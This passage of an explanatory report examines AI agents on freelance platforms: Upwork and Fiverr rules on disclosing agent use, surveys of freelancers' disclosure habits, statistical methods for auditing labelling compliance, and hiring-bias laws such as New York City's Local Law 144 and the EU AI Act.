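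A group of real colleagues could produce the same network, so the auditor should check whether the contracts led to any work, whether the ratings arrived within minutes of payment, and whether the money later returned to the payer. Outsiders can see public reviews but usually not the payments, so they can identify a suspicious group but will often need the platform's help to prove fraud.

### When honest use of AI hides good workers

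Clients can lose useful information even if nobody cheats. Before language models, a tailored cover letter on Freelancer.com showed that a worker had taken the trouble to read the job post. Galdin and Silbert scored proposals for coding jobs from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they responded to the post. The average application took only about a minute and a half, but workers who spent more time got higher scores, and those with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

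The average score was 5.2 before ChatGPT and 11.9 for later proposals written with the platform's own AI tool. Among those AI-written proposals, the ones that took more time tended to score lower. Across all later proposals, a high score no longer predicted a five-star result. Employers partly adjusted by giving less weight to proposal quality. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. Afterward, it helped only as much as cutting the bid by $14.85.

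The estimated 19% fall in the hiring of high-ability workers comes from a simulation, in which employers also hired the least able fifth 14% more often. Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to data from before ChatGPT and removed written proposals as a source of information. In the real market, employers still gave proposals some weight, so hiring may have changed less. *Signaling in the Age of AI*, the other study of cover letters on the platform, found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. Both studies could be right, because the simulation predicts falls of only 1.5% in hiring and 5% in average wages, and who gets the work can change even when the overall hiring rate is stable.

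Upwork clients' shift towards price has grown over time. To measure it, Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win, then measured how much the prediction depended on price and on everything else in the profile. They compared types of work with high and low exposure to AI, before and after ChatGPT. By the final year, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*, price had become about 1.8% more important in the most exposed work, and everything else about 10.1% less important. Cheaper freelancers in that work won 7.9% more contracts.

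The weight of price changed only slightly. Siddiq and Zhang took profiles and hourly rates from a single snapshot in March 2026, so their data don't exactly match what earlier clients saw and leave out freelancers who had closed their accounts. They also can't fully separate a change in clients' tastes from a change in the jobs that clients post.

Manipulation can be hard to distinguish from the ordinary effects of AI on a market. If cheap bidders start to win more often and good ratings count for less, someone may be flooding the market with fake accounts, or clients may have decided that AI makes freelancers more alike. An auditor who suspects fraud in animation, for example, could compare it with other types of work equally exposed to AI over the same months. If ratings lost value only in animation, that would be a better reason to investigate than if they lost value everywhere.

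## What must users of AI agents disclose on freelance platforms?

Auditors would have less to investigate if people disclosed their use of AI agents. In 2026 Upwork introduced a mandatory label for messages that agents write. Fiverr doesn't require freelancers to disclose their tools unless the client has asked for work without AI. Few freelancers volunteer that they use AI, and clients can't tell from a label alone how much an agent did.

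### Upwork's rules for outside agents

In March 2023 a freelancer asked on Upwork's forum about the company's position on ChatGPT. Users argued about it for almost a year before Upwork closed the thread (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, 2026). Upwork changed its terms in September 2025. Freelancers may use generative AI but may not present its output as their own original work, particularly if the contract forbids AI (Eurofound, *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS*, 2025).

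Those terms dealt with people who use AI tools. On 10 August 2026, Upwork opened its server for outside agents to every client and freelancer, explaining that agents were trying to log in on their users' behalf (Upwork, 2026). Each connection runs through a user's authenticated account, so Upwork can trace an agent's actions to the account holder.

Upwork began with an invitation-only test version. Its rules took effect on 30 June, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The rules divide an agent's actions into three groups, and Upwork's current help pages group them in much the same way.

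| What the agent does | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| Searches for jobs or freelancers, reads profiles, writes a draft | Nothing |
| Sends a proposal, message or invitation, or publishes a job post | Approve the draft |
| Accepts an offer, funds a milestone or approves a payment | Log in to Upwork and do it personally |

Upwork's help page for Claude says the user must approve a proposal or message before it goes out. A second record from ConductAtlas lists drafting among the things an agent may do without confirmation, but that does not allow the agent to send proposals without approval.

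It is less clear whether an agent needs approval to turn someone down. A client can decline applicants from inside Claude or ChatGPT, and Upwork then notifies them. Upwork lists job posts, proposals, invitations, messages and milestones as examples of drafts that need approval, but not rejections. A customer quoted in the August announcement said that every action "that changes anything" needed explicit confirmation, which would include rejections. Even if confirmation is required, the client may simply approve whatever the agent recommends. Applicants would probably like to know whether a person read their proposals, but the label requirement covers only what agents write, not what they decide.

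Under the June terms, every proposal, message, job post or invitation that an agent generates must carry a standard label saying so. Users may not remove, hide or misrepresent the label. They are responsible for everything the agent does as if they had done it themselves, so a freelancer whose agent promises a two-day turnaround has made that promise. Upwork caps its liability to a user for the test version at $10, according to ConductAtlas' *MCP Beta user liability capped at $10*.

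ConductAtlas recorded that the labelling duty was still in the terms after a revision on 7 July. But neither Upwork's help page for Claude nor its page for ChatGPT mentions a label. The test terms apply only until a user accepts replacement terms, so the public version may have a different rule.

An agent that uses Upwork through a web browser instead of the official connection would probably break a separate rule. Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly* bans unapproved software that sends requests automatically or acts faster than a person could. Penalties range from a warning to a permanent block. Developers can apply for an API key, which lets an approved program use the site, but they still can't send proposals in bulk.

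Freelancers can still ask a chatbot for a proposal and paste it into Upwork by hand. The label requirement in the June terms applies to agents that users connect to the site, so the same proposal could carry a label if an agent submits it but not if the freelancer does.

### Fiverr's rules

Fiverr allows AI in every category of service and warns clients that freelancers don't necessarily disclose all their tools. A client who wants work made without AI should ask for it before or immediately after placing the order. The freelancer then has to honour the request and explain how she intends to work.

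If the tree-care company says nothing about AI, Nora the animator may use it for much of the advertisement without mentioning it. She can't send the model's output unedited, because Fiverr requires freelancers to refine AI output and adapt it to the client's needs. Fiverr also treats AI as a support for a freelancer's skill and effort, not a replacement, so an account run entirely by an agent would be hard to justify.

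When a client complains about AI use, Fiverr looks at what the client asked for, the quality of the work, how much the freelancer contributed and how both sides communicated. A client who never mentioned AI has a weaker case. If Fiverr finds that the freelancer lied about using AI, it may cancel the order, refund the client and permanently suspend the freelancer's account.

Fiverr's *Community Standards* also ban fake accounts and AI-generated imposters made to mislead people. Another clause forbids automated decisions in sensitive areas, including employment. Fiverr doesn't define "employment", but if it covers choosing a freelancer, the clause bars a client's agent from rejecting bidders by itself.

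### When the client is an agent

On RentAHuman, workers expect their client to be an AI agent. The agent searches for people by skill, location and price, posts a task and pays once it is done. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, by the platform's own count. Most tasks are physical, such as collecting a package or attending a meeting, and the agent pays from its own digital wallet, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

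A worker on a marketplace where AI agents hire people still needs to know who is behind the agent, which may matter more than knowing that an agent posted the task. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined tasks on one such marketplace and found people using it for fraud. Some used software connections to offer money for help with credential fraud, and others used the ordinary website to look for people to act as identity proxies. People intended the fraud, and the software only automated their requests.

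Gigclaw, another site where agents hire people, never reveals a worker's identity to clients. Clients receive the finished work and anonymised performance data. This protects workers from strangers, and an agent that never sees a name can't discriminate by the race it suggests, but clients also can't check who did the work.

Amazon Mechanical Turk bans bots from answering tasks, rather than requiring users to label them, because tasks on the site call for human judgment, according to its *Acceptable Use Policy*. The Prolific-funded study of survey platforms found that the ban hasn't kept agents out. The site closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Participation Agreement*.

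### Do freelancers tell clients about AI?

Hwang and colleagues interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed another 100 freelancers and 145 clients. About 79% of the freelancers used AI in their work. Of the 41 interviewed, five told clients about it from the start, nine mentioned it while stressing that they stayed in control, eight decided case by case, 16 disclosed it only when asked, and three never disclosed it.

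In the surveys, 26% of clients expected freelancers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. This may be partly because freelancers think clients already know. Nearly two-thirds believed clients could usually recognise AI-assisted work by looking at it, and one interviewee took a client's silence as "a silent 'yes'". Clients rated their own ability to recognise it at only 3.11 out of 5.

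Freelancers also infer permission to use AI from the job. One said that a request for 500 spreadsheet tasks by next Wednesday is "a clear green light for AI." Another thought it better to use AI without asking and apologize if a client objected, since few do and AI saves so much time.

Freelancers can misread clients' written AI policies. Hwang and colleagues collected such policies and showed them to 100 freelancers, who assumed that restrictive policies allowed more AI use than the clients intended and that the most permissive ones allowed less. The policies were also often confusing. For instance, some clients who said "no AI" still allowed it for drafting or administrative work.

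A ban on AI can make freelancers less likely to disclose that they used it. Clients who prohibited AI wanted to be told about any violation, but freelancers often thought they should stay silent because speaking up would only confirm their misconduct. This is a problem for Fiverr's approach, since a client who asks for work without AI gives a freelancer who has used it a reason to hide it. When a policy allowed some AI use, about half of the freelancers thought they had to volunteer that they had used it, but most clients didn't think this was necessary.

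The samples are small, and people may not do what they say in a survey. The study also asked about AI tools, not agents. Although 81% of clients encouraged some use of AI, fewer than 5% wanted it to automate the work entirely, so a freelancer who correctly guesses that her client doesn't mind AI could still be wrong to hand the job to an agent.

### When the client can see how much AI a worker uses

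A disclosure rule can also change how people work. *Barriers to AI Adoption* reports an experiment in which the researcher, David Almog, hired workers on Upwork to sort images. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change the answer. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator saw only their accuracy, and in 26.2% when the evaluator could also see how often they switched.

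Workers' final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they didn't get better at deciding when to trust the AI. They rejected useful advice even though they knew the evaluator had instructions to judge them on expected accuracy alone. Telling workers that the evaluator had heard about their good record on Upwork made no difference.

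The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. At the end, each chose whether the public feedback on their profile would emphasise effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also reveal their AI use, the share who chose confidence more than doubled.

The workers had some reason to worry. Almog later rehired some of them to rate one another, and paid each rater according to the accuracy of the person they were paired with. The raters still marked people down for using AI. Accepting three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer did.

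The experiment is good evidence that people rely less on AI when others can see it, but a label on Upwork might have a different effect. Almog's workers couldn't hide how often they switched, whereas a freelancer who worries about a label can paste the agent's text into the site by hand and keep using AI as much as before. Readers tend to penalise known AI use, so she has a financial reason to hide it. The AI's advice in the experiment was also usually worth taking. If an agent makes poor animations, a label that discourages freelancers from using it could improve the work.

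### How to test a labelling rule

An auditor can check fairly easily whether a platform applies its label to agents' messages. She needs a small real job and a client and freelancer willing to help. The freelancer's agent sends messages through the platform's official connection, and the client looks for the label on the website, in the phone app and in email notifications. The auditor already knows that an agent wrote the messages, so she doesn't have to detect AI use. If 100 messages all carry the label, the true failure rate is probably below 3%.

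The client should also ask an agent to summarise the proposals, a use that Upwork advertises. If the summary leaves out the label that every proposal carried, the client may never see it.

It is much harder to tell whether users avoid the label. Suppose an auditor posts test jobs and receives L labelled bids and U unlabelled ones. With q, s and f as in the earlier formula for counting hidden agents, but with q measured on the unlabelled bids alone, the estimated number of hidden agents' bids is

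H = U × (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

and the compliance rate is L ÷ (L + H).

Suppose 60 bids are labelled as coming from agents, 940 are unlabelled, and a detector flags 7% of the unlabelled bids. If the detector catches 90% of agents' bids and wrongly flags 5% of people's, H, the number of unlabelled bids from agents, is about 22 and compliance is 73%. Compliance is 65% if the detector wrongly flags 4% of people's bids, and 84% if it wrongly flags 6%. Even if the auditor knew the error rates exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would leave a range for compliance from about 60% to 94%.

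A coding job on Freelancer.com attracts about 17 applications, so collecting 1,000 bids would take about 60 test jobs. Scraping bids or labels from Upwork would be quicker, but Upwork prohibits this even for people with an API key. A precise estimate of compliance will probably require the platform's cooperation.

An outsider could more easily measure how much disclosure depends on being asked. She could post similar jobs and add the sentence "Please tell us if an AI agent wrote or sent this proposal" to a randomly chosen half. By the formula for callback gaps, about 60 bids in each group are enough to detect a rise in disclosure from 10% to 30%. The bids should come from many different jobs, because everyone who bids on the same job sees the same wording. The increase would show how many people disclose only when asked, but not how many still lie when asked.

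The same approach works for Fiverr's rule on requests for work without AI. The auditor orders many short articles and randomly asks for half of them to be written without AI. Suppose a text detector with the same error rates, 90% and 5%, flags 60% of the ordinary articles and 25% of the others. The request has reduced AI use by

(60 − 25) ÷ (90 − 5) = 41 percentage points

The estimate would be 43 points if the detector wrongly flagged 8% of human articles, because most of the error cancels out when the auditor compares the two groups. The share of freelancers who ignored the request is a little less certain, at 24% with the first error rate and 21% with the second. The auditor should also count freelancers who turn down the order because they can't do it without AI, since they obeyed the rule.

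### What a label leaves unsaid

Suppose the tree-care company receives a labelled proposal from Nora. She may have told an agent exactly what to write, or edited its draft for half an hour. Or she may have approved forty proposals that morning without reading any of them. The label is the same in every case, so the company can't tell from it how much attention she gave the job.

An unlabelled proposal is no easier to interpret. Nora may have written it herself or pasted it from a chatbot, or an agent may have sent it through a browser against Upwork's rules. Clients who get used to labels may assume that unlabelled messages come from people, which would make hidden agents more convincing.

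The label that ConductAtlas describes discloses that an agent created the text. It doesn't have to identify the model, although the model would matter a great deal if the agent will also make the animation. The company also can't learn from the label what instructions the agent was given, or whether the same agent is bidding on behalf of several other animators.

Hwang and colleagues propose replacing yes-or-no labels with a "disclosure ladder", in which the duty to disclose grows with the AI's contribution. Minor help such as proofreading might need no disclosure, while support with the work might need a brief note. If AI made a substantial part of the work, the freelancer would describe the process. Fully automated work might need the client's approval in advance, or an audit.

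Freelancers would still have to decide how much help counts as minor, and the study found that they often disagree with clients about this. Both groups considered proofreading minor. Freelancers usually thought the same of emails, but clients considered emails to customers major. Clients also considered coming up with ideas major, whereas many freelancers thought early brainstorming was minor. A platform would need to give examples for each type of work.

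A platform could check some of these claims against its own records, such as how long a user had a draft open and how much of it she changed. If Nora approved a 300-word proposal after two seconds, she didn't read it. But those records would cover only the proposal, so if the company cares who makes the animation, it has to ask Nora before she starts.

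## Which laws require audits or notices when AI is used in hiring?

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest law requiring employers to audit hiring software for bias. It has required a yearly independent audit since July 2023, but few employers have published one, and the city has rarely enforced the law. Most other laws require notices, records or human review instead. Several don't cover freelancers, and none seems to require an audit of an AI agent that applies for work on someone's behalf.

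### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to help choose people for jobs or promotions, if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The law covers screening even when a person makes the final decision. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and explains what employers have to do in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

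The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require results by age or disability, so a legally sufficient audit could miss the bias against older candidates that Bone and colleagues found. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped build the tool. The city doesn't approve or license auditors.

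The employer must then publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the rates and ratios for each group. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool, though a general notice on its careers page is enough. Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to change anything if the results suggest bias, but other discrimination laws still apply.

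When a tool scores people instead of accepting or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's real cutoff. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, but one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of the first group and 45% of the second score above the median, so the impact ratio is 0.82 and passes the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it selects 12.2% of the first group and 7.8% of the second, so the ratio is 0.64 and fails.

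An employer can also rely on data pooled from several companies, even if those companies were hiring for different positions, as long as the employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling can hide large disparities in particular jobs, as the pymetrics records showed.

### How employers avoid an audit

A tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. A company that bases 40% of its decision on a screener's score and 30% each on a test and an interview needs an audit. If it gives all three equal weight, it can argue that the same software doesn't require one. According to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, an earlier draft of the law covered most such tools.

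The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific position, so it does not require an audit or a notice when an employer uses AI to search a bank of résumés and decide whom to invite to apply.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tried to find out how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the rest of the labour market.

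These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and some may have sent notices only to applicants, while the students did not apply. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. An outsider can't check such answers without knowing what software an employer has and how much weight its recruiters give to the output. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

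Companies also have a financial reason to keep an audit private. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one that continues all year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights, but the team published its data and code.

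In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, but the results differ largely because the 53% is a share of audits, not of individual ratios. Their 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about half of all reports would include at least one. Many groups in these audits are small, so a single low ratio may reflect chance.

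A bigger problem is that about 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. The law allows this when an employer has too few records, but the city has set no standards for test data. At least one audit used randomly generated scores, which can't reveal bias because they have nothing to do with how the tool treats people.

Even audits of real applicants often lacked information about their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to infer it from names. This was true of 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing information could matter. If an auditor knows of A applicants from a group, of whom the tool selected S, and x more applicants might belong to it, the group's true selection rate lies between

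S ÷ (A + x) and (S + x) ÷ (A + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 90 of 200 women (45%), and another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. The reported impact ratio is 0.90. If those 100 were all women and the tool rejected them, the true rate for women would be 90 out of 300, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If they were all women and the tool selected them, women would have a higher selection rate than men.

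Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the applicants whose demographics are known, 28% could still be below 0.8. One auditor nonetheless gave tools a "pass" when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

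### How the city has enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law for the period from July 2023 to June 2025, and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) mostly waits for complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. All 32 had published something, so neither review shows how many employers ignore the law completely.

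Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and to get more technical help with reviews. It declined to study why it gets so few complaints, to create a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the violations the comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But few complaints is poor evidence that employers comply, because most applicants can't tell what software assessed them. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, carries out the audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement.

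Sam Levine became DCWP's commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes lawsuits and settlements over delivery workers' pay and action against hidden fees, but doesn't list hiring software among the agency's priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

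### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The supplier has to examine its data for possible bias, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The employer has to assign someone to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell applicants about it. Suppliers of recruitment tools normally check their own compliance, so the Act doesn't require an outside audit like New York's. Giving a ranking less weight than an interview doesn't exempt an employer, because systems in this category that profile people always count as high-risk.

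These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the EU adopted a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date for recruitment systems to 2 December 2027, according to Heuking (2026). The amendments also widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes. An auditor can't compare selection rates by ethnicity without knowing applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive.

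The AI Act's category includes "access to self-employment", so it appears to protect freelancers too. It may also create duties for a client that uses a general chatbot to reject them. If the chatbot's supplier didn't intend it for recruitment, a company that uses it that way can take on the supplier's duties. Those duties include technical documentation, which the tree-care company probably doesn't expect to need when hiring one animator.

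The Platform Work Directive applies to the platform rather than the client. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers automated decisions that restrict a worker's access to assignments and decisions to close an account, and it requires transparency, human oversight and a way to have decisions reviewed (Wang 2026, *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*). Platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment, at least every two years. This is closer to a recurring audit than anything in the AI Act, though the platform conducts the evaluation itself.

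Self-employed workers have these protections too, except that the right to an explanation and a review doesn't cover "business users" under an older regulation on online platforms. That regulation defines them as those who sell to consumers. Nora, the animator, therefore seems to keep the right when she works for the tree-care company, but may lose it on a platform where she makes wedding videos for couples. The older regulation would still give her a complaint procedure and a description of the main factors in the platform's ranking.

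Wang points out that a freelancer may slowly disappear from search results without any single decision that she can challenge. Her bookings could also fall because demand fell or her ratings changed. A reviewer would need dated records of her ranking and of the available work to tell these causes apart. If a client's own agent turned her down, the platform may not have made any decision.

### California, Illinois, Colorado and Ontario

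California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated decisions and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. The regulations don't require an audit, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that never tested its screening tool may have a harder time defending its use.

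Separate privacy regulations in California do more for freelancers. They apply to larger businesses that let software make important decisions with little or no human involvement, and they explicitly cover decisions about "independent contracting opportunities". From January 2027, these businesses must give notice before they use the software and, in some cases, let people opt out. The rules don't apply to a client that has a person seriously review each decision.

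Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in recruitment or hiring, even unintentionally. Employers may not use zip codes as a substitute for race or another protected trait, and they must give notice when they use AI for these decisions. The law doesn't require them to test the AI first.

Colorado's first AI act, passed in 2024, would have required companies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including through risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The state postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The new act was signed on 14 May 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027. It removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes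 the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. An applicant in Colorado may therefore learn that software influenced a rejection even though no one has checked it for bias.

Ontario's rule is the simplest. Since January 2026, employers with at least 25 employees have had to say in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. They don't have to name the tool or describe what it does. If most large employers use AI somewhere in the process, almost every advertisement will include the same statement, which won't help applicants choose between jobs.

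### Freelancers and applicants' agents

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover independent contractors? | Does it reach an agent acting for the applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force | Probably not | No |
| EU AI Act, recruitment duties | From December 2027 | Apparently yes | Probably not |
| EU Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Yes, with an exception for some business users | No |
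| California civil rights regulations | In force | Generally no | No |
| California privacy regulations | Hiring duties from January 2027 | Yes | Probably not |
| Illinois | In force | Generally no | No |
| Colorado | From January 2027 | Unclear | Probably not |
| Ontario | In force | Generally no | No |

Freelancers have some protection outside these laws. New York City's general Human Rights Law covers them, for example. A US federal statute, Section 1981, bans racial discrimination in all contracts, including freelance ones, but a freelancer has to prove that the discrimination was intentional. The statute is therefore much more useful against a screener that reacts to names than against one that rejects people with gaps in their work history.

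All the laws in the table regulate whoever evaluates or chooses workers, but an applicant's agent can also cause unfairness. Suppose a service finds openings and applies on people's behalf, and it sends women's applications to lower-paid jobs than those of equally qualified men. The women would lose income even though no employer had rejected anyone, and every employer's impact ratio could look fine.

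Title VII, a federal statute, might apply to the company behind such a service. It covers employment agencies, which it defines to include anyone who regularly obtains opportunities for people to work for an employer. No court seems to have decided whether this includes a company that runs job-application agents. Even if it does, Title VII would let the women sue but would not require the company to audit its agent.

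### Why job applicants can sue Workday

Employers usually rent hiring software from a vendor, and US discrimination law mainly regulates employers. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, tests whether rejected applicants can sue the vendor as well. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability at the many companies where he had applied.

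Mobley argued that Workday was an employment agency or, failing that, an agent of his prospective employers. An agent is a person or company that acts for another, and the federal discrimination statutes count an employer's agents as employers. In July 2024, the court rejected the employment agency argument because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates for its customers. It accepted the agent argument as plausible because those customers had allegedly handed Workday a traditional part of an employer's job, rejecting some candidates and advancing others (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)).

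Whether a software vendor counts as the employer's agent depends on what its software does. A company that sells a spreadsheet is not an agent just because a recruiter sorts applicants in it. But software that recommends some applicants and rejects others does work that a recruiter would otherwise do. Without this rule, an employer could hand screening to a vendor, and applicants might have no claim against the company that designed the discriminatory test. Software can't be sued, so the defendant is Workday.

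On 16 May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which may include millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace (2025). This let Mobley notify others and invite them to join. In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have read the statute that way, while the district court hearing Mobley's case took the opposite view in 2017. The question could therefore reach a higher court.

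Workday also argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply to the case. At a hearing, the judge called this argument "odd" for a company based in California and suggested it would expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states (Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). In June 2026 the court let the California claims proceed (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminated.

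### The federal retreat

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, supported Mobley earlier in the case, relying on its own guidance about adverse impact from hiring algorithms. It has since deleted that guidance. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*).

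Applicants can still sue over disparate impact despite the order, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. States can also enforce their own laws, and New York State recently amended its human rights law to set out when disparate impact is illegal. But a private applicant rarely has the data a regulator can demand, such as selection rates for everyone who applied. Mobley's case was still at a preliminary stage more than three years after he filed it.

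The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may influence what a state passes. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Colorado's first act faced a federal legal challenge and criticism from industry before the state replaced it. It is hard to tell how much each contributed to the change, because the governor had already expressed reservations when he signed the act in 2024.

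### Should governments require audits?

The best argument for mandatory audits is that disparities in AI hiring decisions are otherwise likely to go unnoticed. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, outside researchers seldom get access to a screening tool, and an employer that tests its own tool may create evidence for a lawsuit against itself. A required audit can also find a disparity before thousands of people have lost out on jobs, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards.

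Critics object that audits cost money and may achieve little. Many employers rent the same tool, so requiring each of them to commission an audit means paying repeatedly for much of the same work. Auditing the vendor once would be cheaper, but it would leave out each employer's cutoff and instructions, which can change the result. Employers may also stop using the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some in New York have done so. Applicants gain nothing if the recruiters who replace the software are more biased, and no law in the table requires an audit of recruiters.

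New York's experience supports the complaint about box-ticking. An audit of random numbers costs an employer money and gives applicants no useful information, and a "pass" based on a small fraction of applicants may mislead them. But many of these failures result from how the city wrote its law. Employers decide whether it covers them and choose their own auditor, and the law does not require results to be collected centrally. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to a public repository in a standard format, keep old versions available and test for bias against more groups. Those changes would make bad audits easier to spot, but they would not identify employers that wrongly claim to be exempt. A regulator could find those employers only by inspecting hiring systems without waiting for a complaint.

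Protecting employers that publish honest results is harder. A law could shield them from lawsuits based on their own audits, but applicants who had suffered discrimination would lose useful evidence. A law could instead let employers report confidentially to the regulator, but researchers were able to discover the faults in New York's audits only because the audits were public. A limited shield for employers that promptly fix a disparity might be a reasonable compromise, but no law in the table offers one.

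A yearly audit by each client would make little sense on a freelance platform. If 17 people apply and the client hires one, every group except that person's has an impact ratio of zero, however fair the choice was. The platform handles thousands of similar jobs and could calculate meaningful selection rates, so it would work better to require the platform to do the audit, or the vendor whose agent screens applicants for many clients.

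## How can an AI agent be made to identify itself and prove whom it acts for?

A client who receives a proposal from Nora, the animator, might want to know four things about its sender:

- whether an AI sent it
- whether it came from a particular agent, such as the one that made a good video for another company last month
- whether that agent acts for Nora, and what she has authorised it to promise
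- whether Nora is a real person with only one account

An agent can admit to being an AI and still lie about whom it works for, and a real person can lend her name to someone else's agent. Disclosure laws mainly deal with whether an AI is involved. Digital signatures and identity credentials can establish whom the agent acts for if the principal cooperates, but they can't expose an agent whose principal lets it use a human account and says nothing.

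### What EU law requires of an agent that bids

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A grace period until 2 December covered only the machine-readable marks that AI-generated content must carry.

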